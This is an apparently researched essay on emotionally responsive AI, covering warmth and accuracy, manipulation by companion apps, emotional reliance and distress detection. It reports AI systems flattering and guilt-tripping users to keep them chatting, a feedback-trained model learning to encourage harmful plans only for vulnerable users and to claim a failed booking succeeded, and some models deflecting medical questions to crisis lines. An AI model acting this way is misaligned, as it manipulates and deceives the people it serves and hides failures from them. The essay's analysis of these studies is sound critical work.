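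*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to do something similar through training. The resulting models were warmer than the originals and safer than models with ordinary warmth training, but their scores on a standard knowledge test dropped modestly. The paper proposes that warmth and compliance lie in similar directions within a model's activity, so training that increases one also increases the other. The measurements support this only partly, because ordinary warmth training also reduced the overlap. Safety in this sense also differs from correcting a sad user who is wrong about a medicine.

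Attending to a user's feelings can make a model less accurate even when it doesn't flatter them. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. The original Llama-8b's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis-support services instead of answering the question. Yet the same remarks raised honesty scores in every model they tested this way. Emotional language evidently makes some models more careful, but their careful responses don't always answer the question usefully.

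Models still behave worse in longer conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested newer models for undesirable behaviour, including flattery and deliberately human-like speech. Grok 4.7 did best over several turns, but still failed at least one check in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of opening questions. Some increase is inevitable because models have more chances to fail in a longer conversation. But two Claude models also fell in the rankings, from fifth and sixth place on opening turns to 11th and 14th in longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often. The benchmark does not test whether warmth causes factual errors, so it can't fill the gap in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Its results do suggest that a good first reply is weak evidence of how a model will behave later in the conversation.

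Companies can't rely on users to complain about overly agreeable AI. Stanford (2026) reports a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng, on AI advice about personal conflicts. Agreeable AI left people less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, but they still preferred it.

### Is lifelikeness a sound goal?

There are some good reasons to make agents lifelike. People who feel heard benefit, at least briefly, and Yin and colleagues' AI-written messages were associated with more hope and less distress. Natural timing also makes a voice agent easier to use, whatever people believe about its inner life.

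Curry and Cercas Curry (2023), in *Computer says “No”*, object that conversational AI soothes and validates emotions without any real basis. They worry that this promotes a narrow idea of happiness as the absence of negative feelings. Their objection fits the support line because the caller's anger keeps them on the phone until somebody returns the money. *Tool or Companion?* adds that people can mistake simulated empathy for genuine responsiveness, and that this encourages them to treat the agent as a person. A company can then use the resulting trust to persuade them, whether or not the agent is reliable.

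Lifelikeness is therefore a poor goal in itself. It raises trust through cues that need not reflect accuracy, and the usual ways of increasing it may reduce accuracy. The experiments on labels also suggest that an agent may lose little by dropping its claims to care or to share a user's feelings. Knowing that a reply comes from an AI undermines those claims more than it undermines the impression that the agent has understood.

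On the support line, a better design would keep the patient timing and the short apology. The agent would then tell the caller that it has found two payments of $60 and requested a refund of one, and that the bank has not yet confirmed the refund. The caller can check each of those statements against their bank account. If the statements are true, the caller has a good reason to believe the agent next time.

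## When does adapting to emotion become manipulation?

Suppose the support-line agent can offer the caller either $60 back or $60 off future bills, and the company prefers the credit because that way the company keeps the money. The agent waits until the caller sounds worn out, then offers the credit. Everything it says is true, and the caller accepts. Many people would call this manipulation, although a considerate human agent also listens for tiredness and chooses when to speak.

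Three simpler cases help show the difference between adapting to emotion and manipulating it. A tutor notices that a pupil is about to give up and points out that two of the three steps are already right. A shop's sales bot waits until a customer's messages sound sad before it recommends an expensive skin cream. A companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner, sounds hurt when the user says goodbye.

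### What makes influence manipulative

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, contrast it with rational persuasion, which gives people facts and arguments that they can examine and reject. The tutor's remark isn't manipulation on this account, because it is evidence about the pupil's work. But the tutor's cheerful tone would count as manipulation, since it lifts the pupil's mood without any argument, and hardly anyone would object to that. The account also doesn't easily explain what is wrong with the sales bot, whose pitch may consist entirely of sound arguments for the cream. Even the companion appeals to reason, since not wanting to hurt someone is a good reason to stay, but the hurt is very probably not real. The philosopher Robert Noggle's version of the idea, which Akbulut and colleagues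 draw on, fits this case better. In his version, a manipulator induces a "faulty mental state", such as guilt about harm that nobody is suffering.

On another account, manipulators exploit a weakness, and most of the argument is about what counts as exploiting. The sales bot is the clearest case, because a low mood makes the cream more tempting but no better. The companion exploits politeness, though it seems odd to call politeness a weakness. The tutor also acts at a weak moment, and its encouragement works because the pupil is discouraged. To excuse the tutor, we have to add that it acts for the pupil's benefit and leaves the pupil with a more accurate view of the work.

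Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) build on this by defining AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that the system hides from them. The sales bot fits this definition because the customer doesn't know that it waited. But the tutor may also hide that it noticed the pupil's mood, while the companion's appeal is in plain view, and people can be swayed by a guilt trip even when they recognise it.

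The idea works better as a test of what would happen if the user knew how the system was responding to their emotions. If the pupil learns that the tutor spoke up because they looked discouraged, the remark still helps, since the two steps are still right. If the customer learns that the sales bot waited for a bad mood, the bot probably loses the sale. A user who learns that the companion produces hurt replies to lengthen sessions should feel less guilty about leaving.

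Akbulut and colleagues also require a manipulator to act deliberately. This condition fits a con artist, but software can produce manipulative replies that nobody chose. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this problem by treating manipulation as a kind of carelessness about whether one's influence gives people good reasons. A company can be careless in this way without meaning any harm.

### By design: replies to a goodbye

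In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. An app can therefore treat a farewell as a sign that one of its more engaged users is about to leave.

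They then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged which were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app, produced none.

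The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. The abstract describes the sample as 1,200 "real farewells", but the farewells did not come from real users, although the apps were real. The figure also depends on a broad definition of manipulation. About a third of the replies counted as manipulative made the user feel that they were leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might also say. Without that category, the rate would still be about 25%. Other replies are much harder to defend, such as those in which the character grabs the user's arm.

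De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether anyone at these companies planned the replies. The replies could come from a developer's instructions, from training or from the way a particular character is written. But Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without such replies, so a company that keeps them after learning about them has made a design decision.

To test whether the replies work, the team had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five lines based on the audit. An "End Conversation" button then appeared, and people could leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was worded differently in the two experiments.

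| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |

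The paper's claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement "up to 14×" comes from the last row. The multiple is large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. In absolute terms, the most effective farewell kept people less than 90 seconds longer.

Curiosity explained why "one more thing" worked, while anger led people to send extra messages after the other lines. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed, and the hurt reply was among the least effective. Of 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One person whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight that evening.

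The teasing line kept people longest and gave them no more reason to quit the app than a neutral goodbye did. A company that removed only what its customers complained about would therefore drop the grabbing and the neediness but keep the tease. The tease is also false in a way, because the researchers had fixed the line in advance and Jessie had nothing in particular left to say.

Participants were paid, had no history with the companion, and said goodbye as instructed, so guilt may well matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. The experiment also concerns emotional appeals more than emotion recognition, since the apps only had to detect a goodbye. An app that could also detect loneliness could target its appeals at lonely users.

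### By objective: more turns per session

A developer can also create pressure to manipulate by choosing what the system should maximise, even without writing any manipulative lines. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a Microsoft social chatbot that started in China in 2014 and had reached more than 660 million users by the time of the paper. Its persona was an affectionate 18-year-old girl. A module tracked each user's emotions, intentions and interests, and a dialogue manager used that information to choose a reply or a new topic. The team's main aim was to maximise the expected number of conversation turns per session, and sessions averaged 23 turns.

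Zhou and colleagues give a reasonable defence of this measure. They averaged it over one to six months, because a bot can prolong a single chat with bland questions but will lose its users if it keeps doing so. They say that skills that finish a task quickly shorten the current session but make people more willing to return. Their objective therefore rewards usefulness to some extent, but it gives a turn that kept the user up too late the same credit as a turn the user wanted.

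*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that XiaoIce's longest session in China lasted 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, and presents long sessions as evidence of its value to users. A session that long could equally be a reason to check on the user's wellbeing.

XiaoIce's developers saw the danger, and wrote that it could make a user take a break after talking for too long, or suggest bed to someone who started a long conversation at 2 a.m. Yet one conversation they chose to illustrate its empathy begins with a tired user saying good night and XiaoIce replying that it isn't sleepy yet. A few turns later the user writes, "Seriously, good night", and XiaoIce answers that it is almost time to say good morning, then asks whether the user ever feels lonely. The conversation goes on for more than 30 turns, and Zhou and colleagues credit it with restoring the user's confidence after a break-up.

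They may be right. The user calls XiaoIce nice and says they are glad of its company, and XiaoIce at one point suggests going to bed. No experiment compared this version with one that accepted the user's first good night, so nobody can say whether the extra turns helped. But a system that maximises turns scores well whether or not they help the user.

### By learning: approval from the wrong users

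Training can produce manipulation even when the developer's goal sounds harmless, such as satisfying users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each new round of training used ratings of the model from the previous round.

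In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. A few approved of replies that encouraged it, while the rest approved of sound advice. Each user came with a short description, which hinted that those in the first group were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still advising everyone else properly.

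Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 users and 20 of them reward encouragement:

- sound advice for everyone earns 980 thumbs up
- encouragement for everyone earns 20
- encouragement for those 20 and sound advice for the rest earns 1,000

Only a policy that singles out the vulnerable users gets the highest possible score. The model must be able to recognise these users, and an affective agent could do so using its estimate of the user's emotional state. The result also held when the description distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility.

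In another setting, the model acted as a booking agent whose booking tool had failed. It learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and gave the lie good ratings.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data hardly reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the agent stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to spot. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original.

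Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided in advance that some would reward harmful replies. Their experiments therefore show how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how common the feedback is. They argue that a small minority of real users would be enough to make a model learn harmful replies. This seems plausible, since people with an addiction may well prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

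OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model had become too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its offline tests and small-scale user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

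Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the update to make the model flatter users, so a definition that requires deliberate manipulation would not cover it, while Klenk's definition, based on carelessness, might. The company found out quickly because the model flattered a great many people, and they posted the results. If the model had flattered only the most suggestible 2% of users, there would have been far fewer complaints, partly because those users are less likely to see anything wrong.

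### How far emotional style changes decisions

Keeping someone in a chat is easier than changing what they do with their money. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk for three minutes to an agent raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The agent had eight versions, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each person then received a virtual €10 and decided how much to donate.

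Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions (p = 0.07), or between emotional and rational appeals. People gave slightly more to pessimistic agents, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.05), and the agent's attitude accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations. Pessimism much more clearly lowered people's mood and made them trust the agent less and think it less competent.

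The paper concludes that pessimistic language can exploit people by putting them in a negative state that makes them comply. But in its own data, people who felt better after the conversation gave more, by about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. The null results are also inconclusive, because the experiment tested some of the styles only weakly. In a separate check, only about a quarter of people recognised the optimistic, submissive agents as submissive. The agents also kept to one style throughout instead of adapting to the donor's emotions.

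In a much larger set of trials, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini 3 Pro to try to influence the views of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India on public policy, investments or food supplements. Some people talked to a model that was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. Others talked to a model that had the same covert goal but was given no tactics and was told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

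On public policy, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both models changed more people's beliefs than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, however, the model instructed to manipulate was better than the other at strengthening views people already leaned towards, and on supplements it changed more people's minds.

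The comparison with cards can't show how much of the influence was emotional, because a conversation can also answer questions and supply more arguments. Earlier work reviewed by Akbulut and colleagues suggests that the arguments matter a good deal. In large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the factual richness of a model's replies did more to persuade people than personalisation did. But Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile persuaded people more than generic ones.

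None of these trials tested the sales bot's method of waiting for a particular mood and then making the offer. The evidence so far suggests that a fixed emotional style has a small effect on decisions, but there is little evidence on well-timed appeals to people whose mood the system has judged correctly.

### Labelling the tactics as they occur

If manipulation depends on being hidden, exposing it should weaken it. Smith and colleagues tested this with DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative tactics during a conversation. They asked 488 people to seek advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. About half the participants had the labels.

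After the agent's third reply, those people saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked any reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When they clicked on a tagged reply, the interface highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained what the agent might be trying to achieve.

Labels made the agent less persuasive. Without them, people moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the agent was promoting. With them, people moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People who saw labels also trusted the agent's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Most didn't argue with the agent about its motives. Fewer than one message in 20 accused it of bias or manipulation, and about 40% offered no resistance.

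The labels were accurate because the agent supplied them. Before each reply, it wrote a plan naming the tactic it would use, and the interface showed that plan to the user. A company that manipulates its customers is unlikely to disclose its tactics this way. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other.

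The experiment also lacked the equivalent of sham adaptation, a version with the same notice and the same number of tags on randomly chosen replies. A general warning that the chatbot might be manipulative could account for much of the effect. No one used the interface with an honest agent, so it may have made people sceptical of all advice. Testing both possibilities would be useful, because a general warning is far easier to provide than accurate labels.

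### Teachers and therapists steer emotions too

Picard's defence is that people influence each other's emotions all the time and often should. This defence is strongest for people whose work we admire, such as teachers, who encourage and sometimes shame their students, and therapists, who deliberately make clients anxious when treating a phobia. The difference between a therapist and a sales bot must therefore lie in how they influence emotions and for what purpose.

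An obvious difference is whose interest the influence serves. The therapist raises the client's anxiety so that the client can later get on a plane, while the sales bot uses the customer's low mood to sell a cream. But motives are usually mixed, since a therapist who charges by the hour, like a companion app, earns more if the client keeps coming back. Professional rules, supervision and an agreed goal limit that temptation. Successful therapy also comes to an end, whereas a system that maximises turns per session has no such end point.

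Good intentions do not rule out manipulation. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A doctor who lies to spare a patient's feelings may mean well and still take a decision away from the patient.

That is why openness matters. A teacher does not have to announce each encouraging remark, but should be able to explain it afterwards without undoing its effect. The therapist usually explains the method before starting. On the support line, the agent could say, "You can have the money back or a credit, and the refund is yours if you want it." A caller who then takes the credit does so knowingly, however tired they are. The offer that depended on their tiredness would not work if the agent were this open about it.

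Consent is the hardest to copy in software. A therapy client who agrees to feel anxious knows roughly what will happen and why, and can refuse the next step. Someone who accepts an app's terms has given very little consent of this kind, particularly if the system learns its tactics later. Schoolchildren haven't consented to their teachers either. Parents and schools consent for them, which is tolerable because other people can see what teachers do and remove them, whereas nobody else sees a private conversation with an AI companion.

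Providing an exit is also not enough to make users feel free to leave. Everyone in the experiment with Jessie had a prominent button for ending the conversation, and many people still stayed to be polite or to hear the one more thing. Leaving is presumably harder after months of attachment. A therapist who looked wounded whenever a client mentioned stopping would be abusing the relationship, even if the client could end therapy at any time.

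By these standards, the tutor's encouragement is acceptable, but the sales bot's timing is not. The companion is harder to judge because some users deliberately choose a clingy or jealous character, as people choose sad films. They have consented to the fiction, so the character can be as jealous within it as the user likes. But when a user says they need to sleep, they are making a decision outside the fiction, and the app should accept it and say good night.

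## What happens when lonely or distressed people rely on one?

Emotional reliance is attachment to a system that displaces a person's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. An app that lets its user log off without protest can still be the only thing that user talks to all week. Heavy use alone doesn't qualify as reliance. A usage log showing an hour of chatbot conversation every night could belong to someone with a pleasant hobby or to someone who has stopped answering friends' calls.

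### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on reliance, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a voice meant to be emotionally engaging. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

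The assigned version made no significant difference to these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had.

The result about voices is causal because participants were assigned voices at random, but the result about heavy use is only a correlation because they chose how long to talk. Talking for longer may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have had more to talk about.

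In an earlier analysis of the trial, the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported that voice was associated with better wellbeing after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment could bias the comparison, because people's hours of use come after the random assignment and may depend on it. Someone who spends an hour a day with a text chatbot is probably lonelier than someone who spends an hour a day with an engaging voice. If so, comparing people with equal hours would favour voice even if it had no effect on wellbeing.

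Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. Software checked more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, without anyone reading them. Most users had fairly neutral or practical conversations, and a small number produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. In a preliminary sample, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text, although people who want to discuss their feelings may be more likely to choose voice.

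The team also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses. Heavy users of the voice mode were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but this was a minority view in both groups. The survey appeared only on the website, while the voice mode had started on phones, so it may have missed many heavy voice users.

### Does talking to a chatbot make people less lonely?

Everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that chatbots could help people who want more social connection, and some experimental evidence supports this over short periods. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion app made people feel less lonely. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that they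 limited the claim to "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week.

Over a month, the effect may reverse. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. Compared with a control group that carried on as usual, the AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, felt more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group rated their conversations as pleasant.

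A trial of this size can detect effects that are real but small. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), describes a planned sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. With a difference that small, the average person in the AI group would be lonelier than about 52% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

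The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on personal matters every day, which the control group wasn't told to do. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes prolong rumination and leave a person less inclined to go out or call somebody, though writing in a diary might have the same effect.

A smaller trial did compare a chatbot with a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

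Observational evidence suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may increase each other. Hedrih (2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and people who used chatbots for company tended to become lonelier. This is better evidence than a single survey because it shows which came first, but something else, such as a divorce, could still cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

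These findings can be reconciled, because a chat that relieves an evening's loneliness can also remove the reason to call a friend. A month of such evenings could leave someone lonelier, even though every conversation helped at the time. The extra dinners eaten alone in France fit this explanation, but the trial did not test it directly.

### Liking it less and missing it more

Chatbots differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what makes people attached to them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) isolated one trait, relationship-seeking. They steered the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B to create five versions that ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences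 and showed an interest in building a bond.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful at any stage. But over the month, people with a relationship-seeking version felt sadder when conversations ended and finished the trial wanting future AI companionship more, both by about 6 points. Their sense that the AI understood them declined.

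The effects on attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, halfway between the unsteered model and the strongest version, which put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over a quarter of the way along the same scale, so commercial models may be approaching the level that creates the most attachment.

This attachment brought no measurable benefit. After a month, people with relationship-seeking versions had about the same emotional and social health as people with cold ones. Those who had discussed personal matters had worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The difference is tiny, but it is in the same direction as the French trial's result and makes daily talk about troubles a more likely cause of harm.

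About 23% of participants came to like the AI less but miss it more, a combination that Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one additional person will show this pattern.

That estimate is fragile. It comes from a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025, which would be 0.05 in the usual two-sided test. The researchers also sorted everyone into four groups by whether their liking and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen, so some people must have been placed in the worrying group by chance. The evidence is stronger for people who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking version, for whom the estimate was one more person for every 11 (p = 0.002).

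The versions in the trial each kept a fixed style and did not become warmer when a user seemed lonely. An agent that detected loneliness could respond by deepening the user's attachment to it, or by suggesting that they call a friend.

### ChatGPT's second model

Reliance builds up over weeks, but a person in distress may need a good answer right away. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that could send a message on a sensitive or emotional topic to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

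Many users did not know to ask. The Decoder reported complaints that the unannounced switching was patronising and that OpenAI had not made clear what triggered it. One user's technical review found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to the stricter model too. These were not necessarily errors, since Turley said the router was meant to cover emotional topics in general. But OpenAI had first presented it as a safeguard for "acute distress", so people had reason to expect it to cover fewer messages.

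If a system switches models without notice when it classifies a user as distressed, someone who has just confided something painful may get a reply in a noticeably different manner and not know why. But a notice saying that the user seems distressed could upset a distressed user and annoy one who was misclassified. A small label on every reply, naming the model that wrote it, would tell users about the switch without commenting on their state of mind.

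### Retraining the default model

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners helped, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the model's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the results.

| Subject of conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Fall in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Score on automated test, before and after |
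|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |

OpenAI summarised this as 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses, meaning responses that do not fully comply with its own guidelines. These percentages are relative, so they don't show how many undesired responses remain.

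The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models did not handle well. A new model would probably score higher on such cases even if it were no better overall. The clinicians' ratings of more than 1,800 responses are a better guide. They show smaller but still substantial gains, although the comparison is with an older model.

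The clinicians agreed with one another about what counted as a good response 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. A score of 97% therefore means that the model nearly always followed OpenAI's guidelines, which clinicians had reviewed, but not that 97% of clinicians would approve of a given answer.

Clinicians might disagree about one of OpenAI's own example responses. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model sensibly answers that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not replace them, and that the user deserves connection with others too. But it also says it is "really glad" the user enjoys their talks, and it ends by asking what makes talking to it easier than talking to people. One clinician might welcome that question as a way to find out what is wrong, while another might think it gives the user one more reason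 to stay in the chat.

### Newer models

Some of these gains were lost in the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, which came out in November 2025 and was more conversational. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that it did slightly worse than the October model on the tests for emotional reliance and mental health, though still better than the August one. Trials with real users also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, but with low statistical confidence because such conversations are rare. OpenAI did not attribute the decline to the more conversational style, and it may have had another cause. GPT-5.2 followed in December with higher scores on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

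In 2026, OpenAI paid more attention to danger that builds gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which simulated users put the model under pressure. That May, OpenAI also described "safety summaries", which let ChatGPT consider warning signs from a user's earlier conversations. Clinicians helped decide when to create a summary and how long the model should consider it. The summaries should help with people who reveal their intentions a little at a time, but one bad evening can also affect how ChatGPT responds to someone later.

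OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released that September, did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test of difficult prompts. Astra also improved significantly on long conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse romantic role-play with users the company knows or predicts to be under 18, and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests for this age group, including the one on emotional reliance.

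These results suggest steady progress within OpenAI's own tests. The scores can't be combined into a single trend starting in October 2025, because the company keeps changing the tests and the software that grades them, and it warns against comparing scores from different system cards.

### Seven false alarms for every true one

Rarity makes distress hard to detect, however good the model. Take a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

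- people at risk whom it flags: 0.95 × 1,500 = 1,425
- other people whom it flags: 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985
- total alarms: 11,410

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alarms are right, or about one in eight. The detector also misses 75 people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and The Decoder calculates that 0.15% of them came to about 1.2 million people a week. With that many users, the same detector would raise about 8 million false alarms a week and miss 60,000 people.

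A router that judges single messages would raise a larger share of false alarms. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector had the same error rates, one in 22 of the messages it flagged would contain such signs.

The 0.15% is uncertain because OpenAI had to detect these conversations to count them. In the example, counting every alarm would suggest that 1.14% of users were at risk, nearly eight times the true figure. Any such count would also leave out people who are at risk but never mention it to ChatGPT.

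The table shows how stricter and looser detectors would do with the same million users, using made-up but plausible error rates.

| At-risk people caught | Others wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Alarms that are right | At-risk people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 51,410 | 3% | 15 |
| 95% | 1% | 11,410 | 12% | 75 |
| 80% | 0.1% | about 2,200 | 55% | 300 |
| 50% | 0.01% | about 850 | 88% | 750 |

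A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose a second test of the 11,410 flagged people catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That leaves about 1,780 alarms, of which 72% are right, but the number of at-risk people missed rises from 75 to about 218. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A second model reading the same ambiguous message would probably repeat the first one's mistake, so the second check needs new evidence, such as earlier conversations or the user's answer to a direct question.

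### What each mistake costs

The best row of the table depends on what happens after an alarm. With the detector that is right one time in eight, seven people get an unnecessary response for each person who needs one. The response is worthwhile if it helps the person at risk more than seven times as much as it harms each of the others.

A gentler reply that mentions a helpline easily passes that test. Most of the seven will lose a few seconds, and some may be glad to be asked. Switching to a stricter model probably passes too, if it still answers the question, but some models don't. The small Llama model, for example, sometimes referred emotional users to crisis services when they had asked about medicine.

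If a provider sent the police instead, seven households would get an alarming visit for each one where somebody was in danger, and other users might start hiding their worst thoughts. In 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy, but it did pass threats against other people to human reviewers, who could refer them to the police. China legally requires providers to respond to extreme emotion, but they still have to choose how strongly to respond to a signal that is usually wrong.

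The harm from failing to detect a distressed user is harder to estimate. At worst, the user dies, but often they just get the default model's ordinary reply. If that reply is kind and mentions sources of help, a miss does far less damage. Retraining the default model is therefore more valuable than improving the router, because a better default also protects users the router misses. The default model must still recognise distress, though, and it can't protect someone who never mentions it.

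### The states' case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight US states filed separate lawsuits accusing OpenAI of breaking their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

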